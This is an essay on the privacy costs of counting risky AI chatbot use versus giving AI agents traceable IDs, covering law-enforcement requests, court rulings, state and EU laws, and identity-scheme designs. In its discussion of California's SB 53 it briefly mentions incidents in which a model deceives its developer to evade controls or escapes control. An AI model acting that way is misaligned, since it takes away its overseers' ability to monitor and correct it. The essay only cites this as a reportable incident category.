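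Government requests are still rare but growing quickly. OpenAI received 13 requests for chat content in the second half of 2024 and 75 in the second half of 2025, and its *Trust & transparency* page lists 146 for the first half of 2026. Requests for only account details, such as names and payment records, rose from 57 to 224 and then to 620 over the same periods. In the second half of 2025, OpenAI handed over content in 62 of the 75 cases, covering 84 accounts. Anthropic received two content requests in those months and complied with both. These counts exclude national security orders, which US law lets companies report only in broad ranges. OpenAI's range was 0 to 249.

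OpenAI has so many users that disclosing 84 accounts doesn't affect the typical user. The risk falls mainly on people the police already suspect, or would suspect if they saw a flag.

Anthropic also lists seven preservation requests, covering 29 accounts. A federal statute lets an agency make a provider keep an account's data for 90 days, without a judge's approval, while the agency seeks a warrant or other order. A provider that promises to delete chats after 30 days may therefore have to keep them longer if an agency requests it.

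### When a lawsuit stops deletion

*The New York Times* is suing OpenAI for copyright infringement and wanted evidence of ChatGPT reproducing its articles. In May 2025 a federal magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to preserve output logs that it would otherwise have deleted. *ChatGPT, Claude, and the Fourth Amendment* (Suarez and Mieczkowski, 2026) reports that these included chats that users had deleted and sessions they had marked as temporary. The court later ended OpenAI's duty to save new chats, but the parties could still use what it had already preserved.

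In January 2026 the court ordered OpenAI to give the *Times* and other publishers 20 million conversations, stripped of identifying details. RoboRhythms' *Federal Courts Just Made Your AI Chats Court Evidence* reports that OpenAI had offered only conversations that mentioned the publishers' works, and that the users received no notice or chance to object.

The court ordered disclosure to newspapers for a copyright case, not to the police, so FRB Law's *The Surveillance State* overstates what the court did when it accuses it of building a surveillance archive that the government could later raid. But while the archive existed, a warrant could have reached chats that users believed were gone. OpenAI told customers that the preservation order didn't cover its Enterprise and Edu plans or developers with zero data retention. Users on ordinary plans lost a privacy setting they had relied on because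 of a dispute they weren't part of.

Published risk totals could prompt similar orders. If a provider reported a jump in requests about explosives and a bombing followed, the victims' lawyers would want the records behind that month's figure.

### When the company calls the police

In June 2025 OpenAI's software flagged an account used for conversations about gun violence. Staff investigated and banned the account. The Star's *AI complicates old Internet privacy risks* (2026) reports that they decided against telling the police because they found no evidence of imminent planning. In February 2026 the account's owner killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia.

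Afterwards OpenAI told the Canadian government that it had made its criteria for contacting the police more flexible. According to a safety notice from April 2026, the company may now refer a case even if the user hasn't stated a target, method or time. This makes it less likely to miss an attacker, but it also leads it to report more people based on predictions of what they might do.

Other referrals have led to arrests. TechSpot's *Your ChatGPT conversations could end up in court, and they're not protected* (2026) reports that OpenAI contacted the FBI about a Florida user who repeatedly described plans to harm an ex-girlfriend. Local police found that the user, Darren Zhou, had also sent her anonymous messages. Zhou pleaded guilty and received eight years' probation. In September 2026 Anthropic reported another Florida user, who had told Claude she would attack a sheriff's office with a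 gun. Police arrested her for making written threats.

The Stored Communications Act, the federal law on data held by communications providers, allows but doesn't require them to disclose content in emergencies involving a danger of death or serious injury. A provider that gave the government only monthly totals could still call the police about any conversation counted in those totals. Police referrals and reliable counts both start with detection, followed by human review.

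According to TechSpot, OpenAI has not published how often it refers cases to the police. It could do so without inspecting any more content, since it already knows which cases it has referred.

### What six companies tell their users

In *When Is Disclosing Private Conversations with AI to the State Justified?*, Cheon, Joo and colleagues (2026) examined what companies disclose about referrals. In October 2026 they collected privacy policies, terms of use and safety notices from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and xAI, and analysed 27 documents.

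The researchers started from contextual integrity and compared chatbot conversations with counselling, email and online posts, where rules already exist for passing information on. From these they drew up eight criteria. A justified referral must involve serious harm, for example, and a person must review it first. The threat should normally be imminent and have an identifiable target, though the researchers would allow narrow exceptions if the company had published them in advance. Three of the researchers independently judged the companies on a total of 48 items, and all three agreed on 41.

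Only OpenAI limited referrals to imminent and credible threats to other people and stated that trained staff review flagged conversations first. But its privacy policy allows it to share data with governments to protect its rights and property, among other purposes. OpenAI doesn't say whether that policy takes precedence over the safety notice that sets the narrower limit. If it does, no company has set a narrow limit. Anthropic's policy covers serious harm "to any person or to property". Google and xAI have only general provisions for disclosing data and don't name the police as recipients.

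None of the six required an identifiable target, listed the facts that lead to a police referral, or promised to tell users afterwards. Five promised, with exceptions, to tell users when a government asks for their data, so a user is more likely to learn that the police requested their data than that the company reported them to the police.

The study covers what companies write, not what they do. The evaluators also wrote the study, so their agreement shows only that they applied their own criteria consistently. But anyone can read the documents and confirm that the promises are missing. A user of these services can't tell whether a flag raised to produce a statistic might also lead to a police visit.

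### Whether the Constitution protects a chat log

The Fourth Amendment restricts government searches, which ordinarily require a warrant based on probable cause. For decades, the third-party doctrine left voluntarily shared records, such as bank statements and dialled phone numbers, outside this protection. Tokson wanted to limit that doctrine.

In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court refused to extend the third-party doctrine to 127 days of a suspect's phone location records. The Court reasoned that the records revealed too much about a person's life and that people don't really choose to share them, because living without a phone is hardly possible.

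The U.S. Supreme Court's *Chatrie v. United States* (2026) went further. After a robbery in Virginia, police made Google identify phones within 150 metres of the building at the time. The government argued that users had given up their privacy by letting Google collect their location. The Court disagreed, six to three, with Justice Elena Kagan writing for five of the majority, according to WilmerHale's *The Fourth Amendment Moves to the Cloud* (2026). The Court compared location histories with emails, documents and photographs, which people reasonably regard as their own even when they are stored on Google's servers.

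A chat log fits that description at least as well as a location history does. Suarez and Mieczkowski make this argument but caution that *Chatrie* is about location. For content, they rely more on *United States v. Warshak*, a 2010 appeals court ruling that the government needs a warrant for stored emails. The digital rights group EFF also argues that chat logs require a warrant. On the other side, Fallon, a lawyer writing about *Chatrie*, points to a ruling by Pennsylvania's highest court that people generally can't expect privacy in their Google searches. Perkins Coie's *Old Doctrines, New Terrain* also reports a concern that courts may see less privacy in a chat that passes through several AI agents and plug-ins, because more companies can read it.

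The federal government seems to get warrants for AI chats. *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models* (Pfefferkorn, 2026) argues that the Stored Communications Act requires them because prompts and responses are the "contents" of electronic communications.

It is harder to say whether a classifier's labels count as contents. The Act defines contents as information about the "substance, purport, or meaning" of a communication, and the label "seeks help with a pathogen" seems to fit that definition. But a prosecutor could argue that the provider wrote the label, so it is a business record that the government can obtain with a lesser order. If courts accepted this argument, the police could get the table of flagged accounts more easily than the conversations.

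### What the police may read after the company has looked

The Fourth Amendment doesn't restrict a private company that searches on its own initiative. If the company then gives what it found to the police, they usually don't need a warrant to examine what the company has already seen. This rule comes from *United States v. Jacobsen* (1984). Federal Express employees opened a damaged package, found white powder and called federal drug agents, who looked inside again and tested the powder. The Supreme Court held that the agents needed no warrant, because looking again told them almost nothing new and the test could reveal only whether the powder was cocaine, which nobody has a legitimate interest in hiding.

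Courts have struggled to apply this rule to software. In *United States v. Ackerman* (2016), AOL's hash matching identified one of four images attached to an email. AOL forwarded the email to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), the American clearinghouse for child abuse reports, where an analyst opened it and looked at all four images. A federal appeals court held that NCMEC was part of the government, or its agent, and had looked at more than AOL had.

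In *United States v. Wilson* (2021), Google's software had matched all four of a user's attachments to known abuse images, but no Google employee had opened them. An appeals court held that the police needed a warrant to open them. Two other appeals courts have ruled the opposite way, partly because the police learn little by opening a file that reliably matches one someone has already viewed.

That reasoning doesn't work for a language classifier, because no one has seen the same conversation before. If a provider forwards a flagged chat that only software has read, the police will probably need a warrant to open it. If an employee has read the chat to check the classifier's accuracy, the police can probably read whatever the employee read without a warrant, if the Stored Communications Act allowed the provider to hand it over. The human review that makes a total reliable may therefore also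 increase what the police can read without a warrant.

A classifier is not much like the cocaine test either. It may also give a yes-or-no answer, but most questions about pathogens are lawful, and many of its flags will be wrong.

### Would a duty to count make the classifier a government search?

So far, providers have classified conversations voluntarily. A law requiring monthly totals could turn that classification into a government search, because a private search becomes the government's if the government compels it or encourages it strongly enough. In *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989), federal rules required private railways to test crews for drugs after serious accidents and permitted them to test in other cases. The Supreme Court treated both kinds of test as government searches.

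Congress avoided this problem in its law on child sexual abuse material. A provider that learns of such material must report it to NCMEC, but the statute expressly doesn't require providers to monitor users or search for anything. Courts rely on this distinction. In *United States v. Rosenow* (2022), an appeals court treated searches by Yahoo and Facebook as private even though both companies had to report what they found.

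Many providers search anyway. OpenAI's *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse* (2025) describes checking uploads with hash matching and a classifier for new images, and monitoring prompts. The company made 126,597 reports to NCMEC in the first half of 2026, compared with the 146 government requests for content. OpenAI explains that a report can contain the illegal material and information about the user, and that NCMEC passes it to the police. Several reports may concern the same person, but this is by far the largest known flow of ChatGPT users' data to the authorities.

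A law on counting could copy this model by requiring providers to publish totals for whatever their classifiers already flag. A company could then report nothing by switching its classifiers off. If the law instead required every provider to screen conversations for biological weapons, a defendant whose chat was flagged could argue that the government had searched it without a warrant. If the defendant won, the court might exclude the evidence. A legislature that wants attackers convicted therefore has a reason to avoid such a mandate.

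The government would have a good reply based on Kerr (2026), who argues in a law review article that the extent of a search depends on what it exposes to human observation, not on how much data passes through a filter. A classifier that only adds to a national total exposes almost nothing about anyone.

The other reply is that some searches without a warrant are lawful because they serve a purpose other than prosecution. In *Skinner*, the Court upheld the railway tests because their purpose was to prevent accidents. But in *Ferguson v. City of Charleston* (2001), it ruled against a public hospital that had tested pregnant patients for cocaine without their consent and given positive results to the police. A mandatory count would resemble the railway tests if its results could never reach the police, but it would be much more like the hospital's programme if it also produced referrals.

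No court has ruled on a law like this, but the cases suggest that aggregation would help it survive only if the law also kept individual flags away from investigators.

### Laws that already require numbers

California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, comes closest to compulsory risk telemetry. It covers companion chatbots, which can meet a user's social needs over many conversations. Operators must have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts, including a notice that refers them to a crisis service. From July 2027, operators must report each year how many of these notices they issued, without personal information about users, and the state will publish the data.

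To comply, the operator has to inspect content, because its software must recognise the suicidal thoughts before it can show the notice. But the law doesn't require an employee to read anything, and the operator can count notices without recording who received them. The inspection also serves the person who wrote the message. If the operator keeps a list of the recipients anyway, a law meant to produce a harmless number will have created a sensitive record that a court could order the operator to disclose.

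California's SB 53, also in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most advanced models to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. These include deaths or injuries caused by stolen model weights or by loss of control of a model, and certain cases in which a model deceives its developer to evade controls. From 2027 the office will publish anonymised, aggregated information about the incidents.

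This law doesn't require anyone to count dangerous requests, and a developer can comply without routinely inspecting users' conversations. The developer may learn of an incident from its security team, a customer or the news. But finding a deceptive model usually means examining its outputs, and investigating almost any incident means reading logs. A developer that rarely inspects conversations will have fewer incidents to report, so a low total could reflect safe models or a lack of inspection.

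New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, has a similar reporting duty with a 72-hour deadline. This duty doesn't depend on routine inspection of users' conversations either. But the short deadline gives developers a reason to keep detailed logs, because reconstructing an incident without them takes longer.

### The European ban on general monitoring

European law limits compulsory inspection more directly. Article 8 of the EU's Digital Services Act bars governments from imposing a general obligation on online intermediaries to monitor what they transmit or store, or to actively look for signs of illegal activity. In a 2019 case about Facebook, decided under an earlier version of the ban, the EU's Court of Justice allowed national courts to issue narrower orders to remove posts identical or equivalent to one already found illegal. A duty to classify every prompt for signs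 of a weapons plot would be much harder to defend as specific.

The ban may not cover every chatbot. It protects services that carry or store other people's information, and lawyers can argue about whether a model that writes its own answers is one of them. OpenAI does report under the Act, citing Articles 15 and 24 in its *Transparency Report 2025*. Article 15 requires companies to publish figures on the moderation they carry out, including indicators of their automated tools' accuracy. As with the American law on child abuse images, a company has to report on the inspection it does but doesn't have to inspect.

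The ban doesn't prevent warrants or voluntary inspection by companies, although the EU's separate rules on scanning restrict voluntary inspection of private messages. Article 18 requires hosting services to tell the police if they become aware of a suspected crime that threatens someone's life or safety. Where that article applies, a company that chooses to inspect content may have to report what it finds, whereas an American company could decide for itself whether to report.

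### What storage puts out of reach

Google's handling of location data is the best evidence that storage choices can keep the state out. According to Pfefferkorn, warrants for data on everyone near a crime scene grew to more than a quarter of all US warrants Google received. In 2023 Google announced that it would move location histories from its own database to users' devices. The Regulatory Review's *The Fourth Amendment Gap in the National AI Framework* (2026) notes that this left little for such warrants to reach, although it did not affect warrants for search terms, which Google still stores.

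The safest way to count dangerous use is to keep only a running total, without storing the conversation or any label linked to an account.

| What the provider keeps | What a warrant could obtain from it |
|---|---|
| Conversations, with flags for each account | Everything, including chats by people nobody suspected when they wrote them |
| Flags for each account, without the text | A list of accounts and categories |
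| Alerts, with the text under the customer's own key | The alerts and account details, but not readable text without the customer |
| Only a running total | The total |

Deleting conversations, as in the second row, protects users less than it seems to, because a remaining list of accounts marked "biological weapons" is still a list of suspects, without the context that might clear them. The arrangement in the third row mostly changes whom the police have to ask, since they can serve a warrant on a bank for records in the bank's own storage.

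Counting people instead of conversations needs a little more care, because the provider has to remember whom it has already counted. It can replace each account name $a$ with a code

$$t = H(K, a)$$

where $H$ is a keyed hash function and $K$ is a secret key that the provider destroys at the end of the month. Until then, the police could make the provider compute the code for a named suspect and check whether it is on the list. Once the key is gone, nobody can connect the codes to accounts, provided that the provider hasn't kept a copy or stored other identifying details with them.

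A court might also order a provider to start keeping what it now deletes, as the *New York Times* case shows. It is less clear whether a court can make a company redesign a system built to keep nothing. In 2016 the FBI sought an order forcing Apple to write software that would weaken the lock on an attacker's iPhone, but dropped the request after finding another way in. A company that runs the count in an enclave, as Google does for Recorder, would at least find it hard to make such a change secretly.

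To check the total, a provider could keep a small random sample of flagged conversations for a few days, without account names, and have reviewers judge them before deletion. A warrant served during those days could still reach the sample, and the text might reveal who wrote it, but the sample would expose far fewer people than a full archive.

Even the strictest of these choices protects people mainly against bulk demands and searches of old records. Police who already have a suspect can look for the chats on the suspect's phone. The Congressional Research Service describes a vandalism case in which a suspect gave officers the passcode and permission to search, and they found questions to ChatGPT about the consequences of smashing windshields.

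## Comparing the privacy costs of aggregate counts and per-agent identity

A provider that keeps only aggregate counts has almost nothing to hand over to a court, but it also can't help a crime victim find out who was responsible. If an AI agent phones a pensioner and defrauds her of her savings, she needs to know who sent it, and she can't learn that from last month's number of scams. Per-agent identity is meant to provide that information. People who prefer aggregate counts consider it more intrusive. Whether they are right depends on what the identifiers record, who can connect them to a person, and whether an identity scheme also requires someone to inspect conversations.

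### What an agent's ID would record

*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes an ID for each instance of an AI system, which is roughly one chat session. The ID would consist of a unique identifier and some attributes that others could look up before dealing with the instance. The paper suggests that a basic version include a document describing the system, a record of incidents involving it, and the IDs of any instances that created this one or that it created. None of this names the user, but the company running the system might keep a table linking IDs to accounts, which hackers could steal or a government could demand.

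Chan and colleagues think it may be appropriate to attach the user's identity only in high-stakes settings, such as when a company's agent works with critical infrastructure. They recommend limited experiments, starting with agents that move large sums or contact people. They also want services to keep admitting agents without IDs.

Linking an agent to a person or company is a separate step, which Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) call identity binding in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*. Someone verifies the person's or company's identity, then attaches it to the agent or to particular actions. They compare this to car registration, where everyone can see a licence plate but finding the owner requires access to the registry. A trusted intermediary could similarly hold the names of agents' users and release them only when necessary, for instance for a lawsuit.

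South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, work out the mechanics using OpenID Connect, a standard that lets people log in to one website with an account from another. The user logs in to an identity provider and registers the agent there. One token, $t_{\text{user}}$, describes the user and another, $t_{\text{agent}}$, describes the agent. The user then signs a delegation token that ties them together:

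$$d=\text{Sign}_{\text{user}}\big(H(t_{\text{user}}),\ H(t_{\text{agent}}),\ \text{permissions},\ \text{expiry date}\big)$$

An airline's website that receives $d$ can check that a specific user has authorised this agent to buy a ticket. How much the airline learns about the user depends on the login, which could be an email account or a more robust digital identity. Websites check the tokens with the identity provider, so it could log every site the agent visits. South and colleagues suggest credentials that reveal only the facts a website needs, though these would take more work to run at scale.

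Other schemes require more or less identification. *Binding Agent ID* (2025) proposes checking the operator's biometrics and managing identities on a blockchain. Web Bot Auth, a proposed internet standard, tells a website only which company operates a bot. According to Tech Policy Press, the payment protocol x402 uses the user's digital wallet to identify who authorised the agent.

### Hiding the person behind the agent

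An agent can prove that somebody is responsible for it without telling every website who that is. China's national identity system for agents does this by splitting the link between an agent and whoever is responsible for it across two government bodies. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026), written by people who work for organisations involved in building the system, explains how this works.

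The Ministry of Public Security verifies a user once, with a face check, and gives the State Information Center a reference number $r$ instead of a name. The Center records which agents belong to $r$. To trace an agent, an investigator needs both bodies:

$$\text{agent}\ \xrightarrow{\text{State Information Center}}\ r\ \xrightarrow{\text{Ministry of Public Security}}\ \text{person}$$

A website sees only proof that some verified person is behind the agent. The Center's database holds agents and the ministry's holds names, so a thief who copied only one could not use it to match names to agents.

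He and colleagues acknowledge the design's limits. Both bodies belong to the same state, and only law and policy stop an authority from compelling both to trace people, perhaps many at once. Neither body tells people they have been traced. Each keeps its own log, and no overseer can currently combine the logs to check a trace from start to finish. The Center can see which agents belong to the same unnamed person. Each service that demands proof also records which agent called and when, and a court can order it to hand over those records. The design therefore protects someone avoiding advertisers much better than it protects a dissident.

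Anonymous credentials give up tracing altogether. Rescorla and Barnes (2026), in *Anonymous Bot Authentication*, describe a version for web bots. A bot first registers with an "anchor", which might check that a real company runs it. When the bot visits a new website, it proves that it has the anchor's approval without revealing which approved bot it is. The proof includes a code, which in simplified form is

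$$c=H(\text{secret},\ \text{website},\ \text{time period})$$

If the bot returns during the same period and pretends to be new, it produces the same code $c$ and the website can refuse it. Another website gets a different code, so the two websites can't connect the visits. This lets websites limit how much each bot does, but they can't audit a particular bot's behaviour or put it on a blocklist.

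Mozilla (2026) is helping to design a related system called PACT, in which an agent could carry its user's credentials. A website would learn little more than whether the user was still below the site's limit. After bad behaviour, the site could lower the limit or refuse to renew the credential without learning who the user was. The design is only a sketch and still needs a rigorous security analysis. *Personhood credentials* (2024) argues for a simpler proof that the holder is a real person, which would be hard for an attacker to obtain many times.

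These credentials are suited to limiting floods of traffic, because an attacker who wants a million accounts would need a great many approvals. But a fraudster who phones one pensioner stays below any reasonable limit, and nobody can use the credential to find them afterwards.

### Identity schemes in 2026

China has gone furthest with per-agent identity. *AI agents get ‘digital ID cards’ under China’s first connectivity standard* (Cao, 2026) reports that in June the market regulator released the country's first national standard for connecting agents, which covers identity codes. *工信部：加强智能体终端设备进网管理* (每日经济新闻, 2026) reports that in November the industry ministry announced that agents on phones, tablets and wearable devices should carry a unique identity code. A code for an agent doesn't necessarily link it to a person. That link was voluntary when He and colleagues wrote, before a launch planned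 for the third quarter of 2026, and they expected the pressure to accept it to depend on how many services demanded it.

Estonia plans to issue "AI ID codes", according to Biometric Update's *Estonia’s AI agent ID plan raises new questions about digital identity*. CPO Magazine compares the code to a tracking number for an agent's actions, with a log of its riskier permissions, such as making payments. The United States had no federal law on AI identity as of April, according to the survey *AI Identity* (2026). That month, the Brussels think tank CEPS urged the EU to start work on a dedicated system, in *AI agents cannot be governed without their own digital identity* (2026).

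### What people gain and lose from identifiable agents

The case for identity rests on things that aggregate counts can't do. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists three: letting people check whom they are dealing with, attributing actions afterwards, and helping someone intervene when an agent malfunctions or does harm. Legal liability is another argument for identity. Safeguards will sometimes fail to prevent harm, and even perfectly detailed monitoring of an anonymous agent can still leave the victim with nobody to sue. The victim has a remedy only if the action can be reliably traced to a specific person or company.

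Opponents worry about everyone else whom the system records. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) warns that audit records also make it possible to track users across services and build detailed profiles of them. In their 2025 paper, Chan and colleagues acknowledge that less anonymity could endanger people, discourage whistleblowers and suppress new ideas. The earlier paper also warns that companies might use the records to rank users and unfairly deny some of them services.

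EFF (2026) objects that if bots must identify themselves cryptographically, a website can shut out competitors, dissidents or anyone who hasn't paid. In a later article, EFF (2026) recalls that Facebook closed the accounts of researchers who used automated tools to study misinformation. These objections concern web crawlers, but an agent doing research or comparing prices visits websites in much the same way. Anonymous credentials partly answer the objection because they prevent a website from singling out one bot, but the website can still reject every bot whose anchor it doesn't accept.

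An agent's ID can also lead investigators to the wrong person. If the ID system is insecure, an attacker can send spam under someone else's ID, and Chan et al. note that innocent users may lack the expertise to show what went wrong. Even a secure system can't stop a criminal from paying someone else to register the agent. He et al. assume that a black market in registrations will appear, as it has under other real-name rules. The people most worth tracing would have the strongest reason to use it, while ordinary users would register under their own names.

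### Who acted and what was said

Suppose a woman discusses her difficulty conceiving with an AI agent for several months and then has it book an appointment at a fertility clinic. A traceable ID could reveal who acted by showing that her agent contacted the clinic on Tuesday morning, while content inspection covers what was said over those months. Most people would probably find the conversation more intimate, but the booking alone reveals a lot about her.

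The text of a conversation can reveal who wrote it, as Anthropic found for some raw conversations when it tested Clio's privacy. Some identity proposals would also disclose content. In their 2024 paper, Chan and colleagues consider including an agent's instructions or stored memory among its identity attributes, with sensitive parts hidden from some recipients. South and colleagues suggest that a delegation token could summarise the agent's goal. If a user's token contained the phrase "arrange fertility treatment", every website that received it would get information that would have stayed inside one company if only the provider's classifier had processed it.

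Agent identity and content inspection also cover different activities. Someone who asks a chatbot how to culture a pathogen, then does the laboratory work by hand, leaves no agent actions to trace. No provider's classifier can inspect an agent that runs on its owner's computer with an open model, but a bank could still demand an ID from it.

A provider's own aggregate count is less anonymous than it seems. A provider that hosts an agent usually knows which account it belongs to and who pays for it, so it can already link a flag to a name or something close to one. A separate agent ID mainly lets outsiders, such as a telephone company or a victim, tell investigators which agent they mean.

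### When identity needs a trigger

Per-agent IDs can help trace harm after it occurs, without prior content inspection. Chan and colleagues (2024) imagine an agent that creates several sub-agents, perhaps on different companies' systems, to make scam calls. The telephone service records each sub-agent's ID and, after some victims complain, passes the records to the police, who contact the companies behind the sub-agents. The links between the IDs lead back to the original agent and its user. The police may get a warrant for the companies' logs, but nobody has to inspect conversations before the first complaint. Chan and colleagues concede that the police could probably trace the calls through internet addresses instead, so the IDs might only save time.

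An attack that hasn't happened yet has no victim to report it. The chance of stopping it can be written as

$$P(\text{stopped})=P(\text{alarm in time})\times P(\text{traced}\mid\text{alarm})$$

if someone always acts on a successful trace. Suppose that only 2% of planned attacks raise an alarm early enough, and that investigators can trace half of those. Perfect identification would raise the share stopped from 1% to 2%. If content inspection raised the share with early alarms to 60%, the same identification system would raise the share stopped from 30% to 60%. The figures are invented, but they show why a supporter of identity who wants to prevent catastrophes will probably end up wanting inspection as well.

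Alarms can also come from other sources. A DNA synthesis company can screen orders, and a bank can notice strange payments. In another of Chan and colleagues' examples, a malfunctioning agent floods discussion forums with spam, several websites report the same ID, and the company running the agent shuts it down. These checks examine what the agent does without looking at its conversations with the user. They work when an attacker's preparations reach a service that is watching for them, but an attacker who only needs advice may never use such a service.

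Identity might also prevent some attacks by deterrence, which needs no alarm. A rational criminal stops when

$$qL>G$$

where $q$ is the chance of being caught afterwards, $L$ is the loss that would follow and $G$ is the gain from the crime. Reliable IDs raise $q$, which should discourage ordinary fraud. They will do little to discourage someone who expects to die in the attack or who has a foreign government's protection, because that person has little to lose from being traced.

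Even some routine features of identity systems need inspection. Chan and colleagues suggest that a trusted third party could certify that nobody had slipped malicious instructions into an agent. This would involve checking the agent's whole history, which they note raises a privacy problem. They also mention comparing users' inputs to detect copies of an agent that someone has tried to pass off as unrelated, and they call such measures more invasive.

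Let $I$ be the privacy cost of inspection and $N$ the cost of making agents traceable. Let $X$ be the extra cost of joining the two records, since a file containing someone's words, name and movements is worse than the same facts in separate places. Totals then cost $I$, identity for helping victims costs $N$, and identity for preventing attacks usually costs

$$I+N+X$$

A comparison between totals and preventive identity therefore includes $I$ on both sides. If the inspection is the same in each case, $I$ cancels, and the remaining question is whether catching individuals is worth $N+X$. If the aim is to help victims, $I$ should not be counted under identity.

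### Three ways to count the inspection

Providers already inspect conversations to enforce their rules, so publishing a total of existing flags causes almost no further privacy loss. Producing a total does reduce privacy further where the company has no flags it can add up, as with Anthropic's contractor chats or Meta's Incognito Chat. Checking the accuracy of existing flags also requires reading some of the conversations.

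Advocates of aggregate counts must apply the same standard to inspection and identity. If inspection adds no privacy loss because providers already do it, then linking hosted agents to customers adds little, because providers already keep accounts and payment records.

Because an aggregate count depends on inspection, one could instead assign it the full privacy cost of that inspection. This is the right figure to give users. If a company tells them that the government receives "only statistics", they should also know that software examined what they wrote. The full cost is a poor guide to whether to publish the statistics, though, because if the provider would run the same classifier anyway, dropping the count restores no one's privacy. Assigning the full cost of one scan to each of spam control, blocking and telemetry would also count that scan three times. The full cost is appropriate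 for a service that would otherwise inspect nothing, such as a model that runs entirely on the user's phone.

For a government considering a reporting duty, the relevant privacy cost is what the duty would add to what providers would do anyway. A provider might have to look for new categories of content, or withdraw a private service because it can't count there. It might also have to keep conversations longer, because a regulator that wanted to recheck a quarterly total against the originals would need the whole quarter's records. Keeping requests for 90 days instead of 30 would triple the number in storage at any time.

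The 2026 dispute over Anthropic's 30-day storage rule suggests that such additions matter to people, since businesses objected to having their requests stored even though Anthropic's software already classified them. But no reporting duty required Anthropic to make that rule. A duty to publish totals might require less storage if running tallies were enough, or more if auditors wanted to check the totals.

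The dispute also shows that this way of counting is flawed because the answer depends on the starting point. A law requiring 30 days' storage for the most capable models would have taken a private option away from Anthropic's customers in May 2026. In July, the same law would have seemed to take nothing from them, because Anthropic had already removed that option. A company could even make a future legal duty seem to take away no privacy by adopting the practice early.

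The problem gets worse over several steps. If $C_0$ is the original privacy cost and $C_n$ the cost after $n$ changes, users have lost

$$C_n-C_0=(C_1-C_0)+(C_2-C_1)+\dots+(C_n-C_{n-1})$$

If governments assess only the changes that laws require, they leave out every term that companies added voluntarily and will understate how much privacy users have lost. They can avoid this by measuring every change against the same baseline. A reasonable baseline is the most private version of the service that providers have shown they can run.

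With that condition, the added privacy loss is the best basis for choosing a policy. Per-agent identity should be assessed the same way. For hosted agents, this means counting the privacy lost through the trail across other services and through any new registry, but not through the customer account that already existed.

### Four regimes

The table is the author's own analysis. Under "ordinary counts", the provider classifies conversations on its normal servers and keeps those it flags. Under "enclave counts", the chatbot and the counting program both run in sealed hardware that releases only noisy totals. "Identity without inspection" assumes a registry that reveals a name only after a complaint and a legal order. "Identity with inspection" adds such a registry to the provider's ordinary classification.

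| | Ordinary counts | Enclave counts | Identity without inspection | Identity with inspection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who learns the content | Provider's software, and staff who check flags | Sealed software only, if the hardware holds | Nobody through the ID, though services see what the agent does there | Provider's software and staff |
| Who learns the identity | Provider, through the account | Nobody through the count, though the provider may still have an account | Registry; services see a code | Provider and registry |
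| What a court order yields | Stored conversations, flags and account details | The total, and any account details | The person behind an agent, and services' records of its visits | All of these, joined together |
| What a false flag costs | A stranger may read the chat; possible suspension or police referral | A small error in the total | After a mistaken complaint or a stolen ID, an innocent person may face an investigation | The costs of ordinary counts, and possibly exclusion from many services at once |
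| Whether a user can opt out | Rarely, except by changing provider or running a local model | Possible, but a voluntary count misses most attackers | Yes while IDs are voluntary, but services may refuse the agent | Hardly, if major services require IDs |

Some of these entries depend on design choices. If the registry uses China's split, neither body can name an agent's user by itself. If an ordinary provider deletes flagged conversations after counting them, a court can obtain much less from it. Anonymous credentials would remove the tracing from the third column, but victims would then lose their remedy.

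Allowing people to opt out is a problem for every regime, because the people it is most meant to find would be the first to leave. Per-agent identity handles this better than aggregate counting, because a bank can refuse a large payment from an agent without an ID while the same agent can still check the weather. A provider can't similarly count only the conversations that matter, because it has to classify conversations to find out which ones those are.

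### Which value judgements change the order

On privacy alone, two comparisons hold under almost any set of values. Enclave counts are no worse than ordinary counts in any row, if the hardware works and the program releases only totals. Identity with inspection is the most intrusive arrangement because it combines the records of two others. The rest of the ranking depends on what a person cares about most.

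| What matters most | Order of preference |
|---|---|
| People shouldn't learn private facts without a specific reason | Enclave counts, identity without inspection, ordinary counts, identity with inspection |
| Nobody should classify private words for another purpose, even with software | Identity without inspection, enclave counts, ordinary counts, identity with inspection |
| A hostile government shouldn't be able to find its critics | Enclave counts, ordinary counts, identity without inspection, identity with inspection |
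| Victims should be able to find out who harmed them | Identity without inspection, identity with inspection, then either kind of count |
| Someone should be able to stop a rare catastrophe | Identity with inspection, ordinary counts, then the other two |

Enclave counts and identity without inspection swap places between the first two rows because people disagree about whether a machine's reading can be an intrusion. Someone who agrees with Posner that it can't will see almost no loss of privacy when a sealed program adds 0 or 1 to a total. Someone who objects to the change of purpose will prefer a system that never examines the conversation, even though it records which agent went where.

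The third row assumes that the hostile government runs the registry and has less control over the provider. If the provider stores its conversations in the same country, ordinary counts could be worse than identity, because the police would get the critics' own words. He and colleagues centre their framework on a similar question, whether people have more to fear from companies or from the state. They conclude that nobody should deploy a system like theirs where courts can't restrain the authority that does the tracing.

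Ordinary counts rank second in the last row because a provider that can read flagged conversations and knows which accounts they came from can already act on what it finds. The published total doesn't help it do so. Separate agent IDs would help mainly with attacks that span several providers or use agents running elsewhere.

People may also disagree about how to add up harm to different users. With aggregate counts, the harm from false flags falls mostly on the people whose chats a reviewer opens. Per-agent identity spreads a smaller harm across everyone with a registered agent, since each leaves a trail that someone could later trace. Which of these worries a person more depends on whether they care more about avoiding serious harm to a few users or avoiding universal record-keeping.

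A government could combine the two regimes, using enclave counts to decide where to spend money on defences and requiring traceable IDs only for agents that make large payments or phone strangers. Humans would then not read most conversations, and most agents would not have a registered owner. But this combination would not catch someone who plans an attack alone with a chatbot, because the enclave would count that person without revealing the account.
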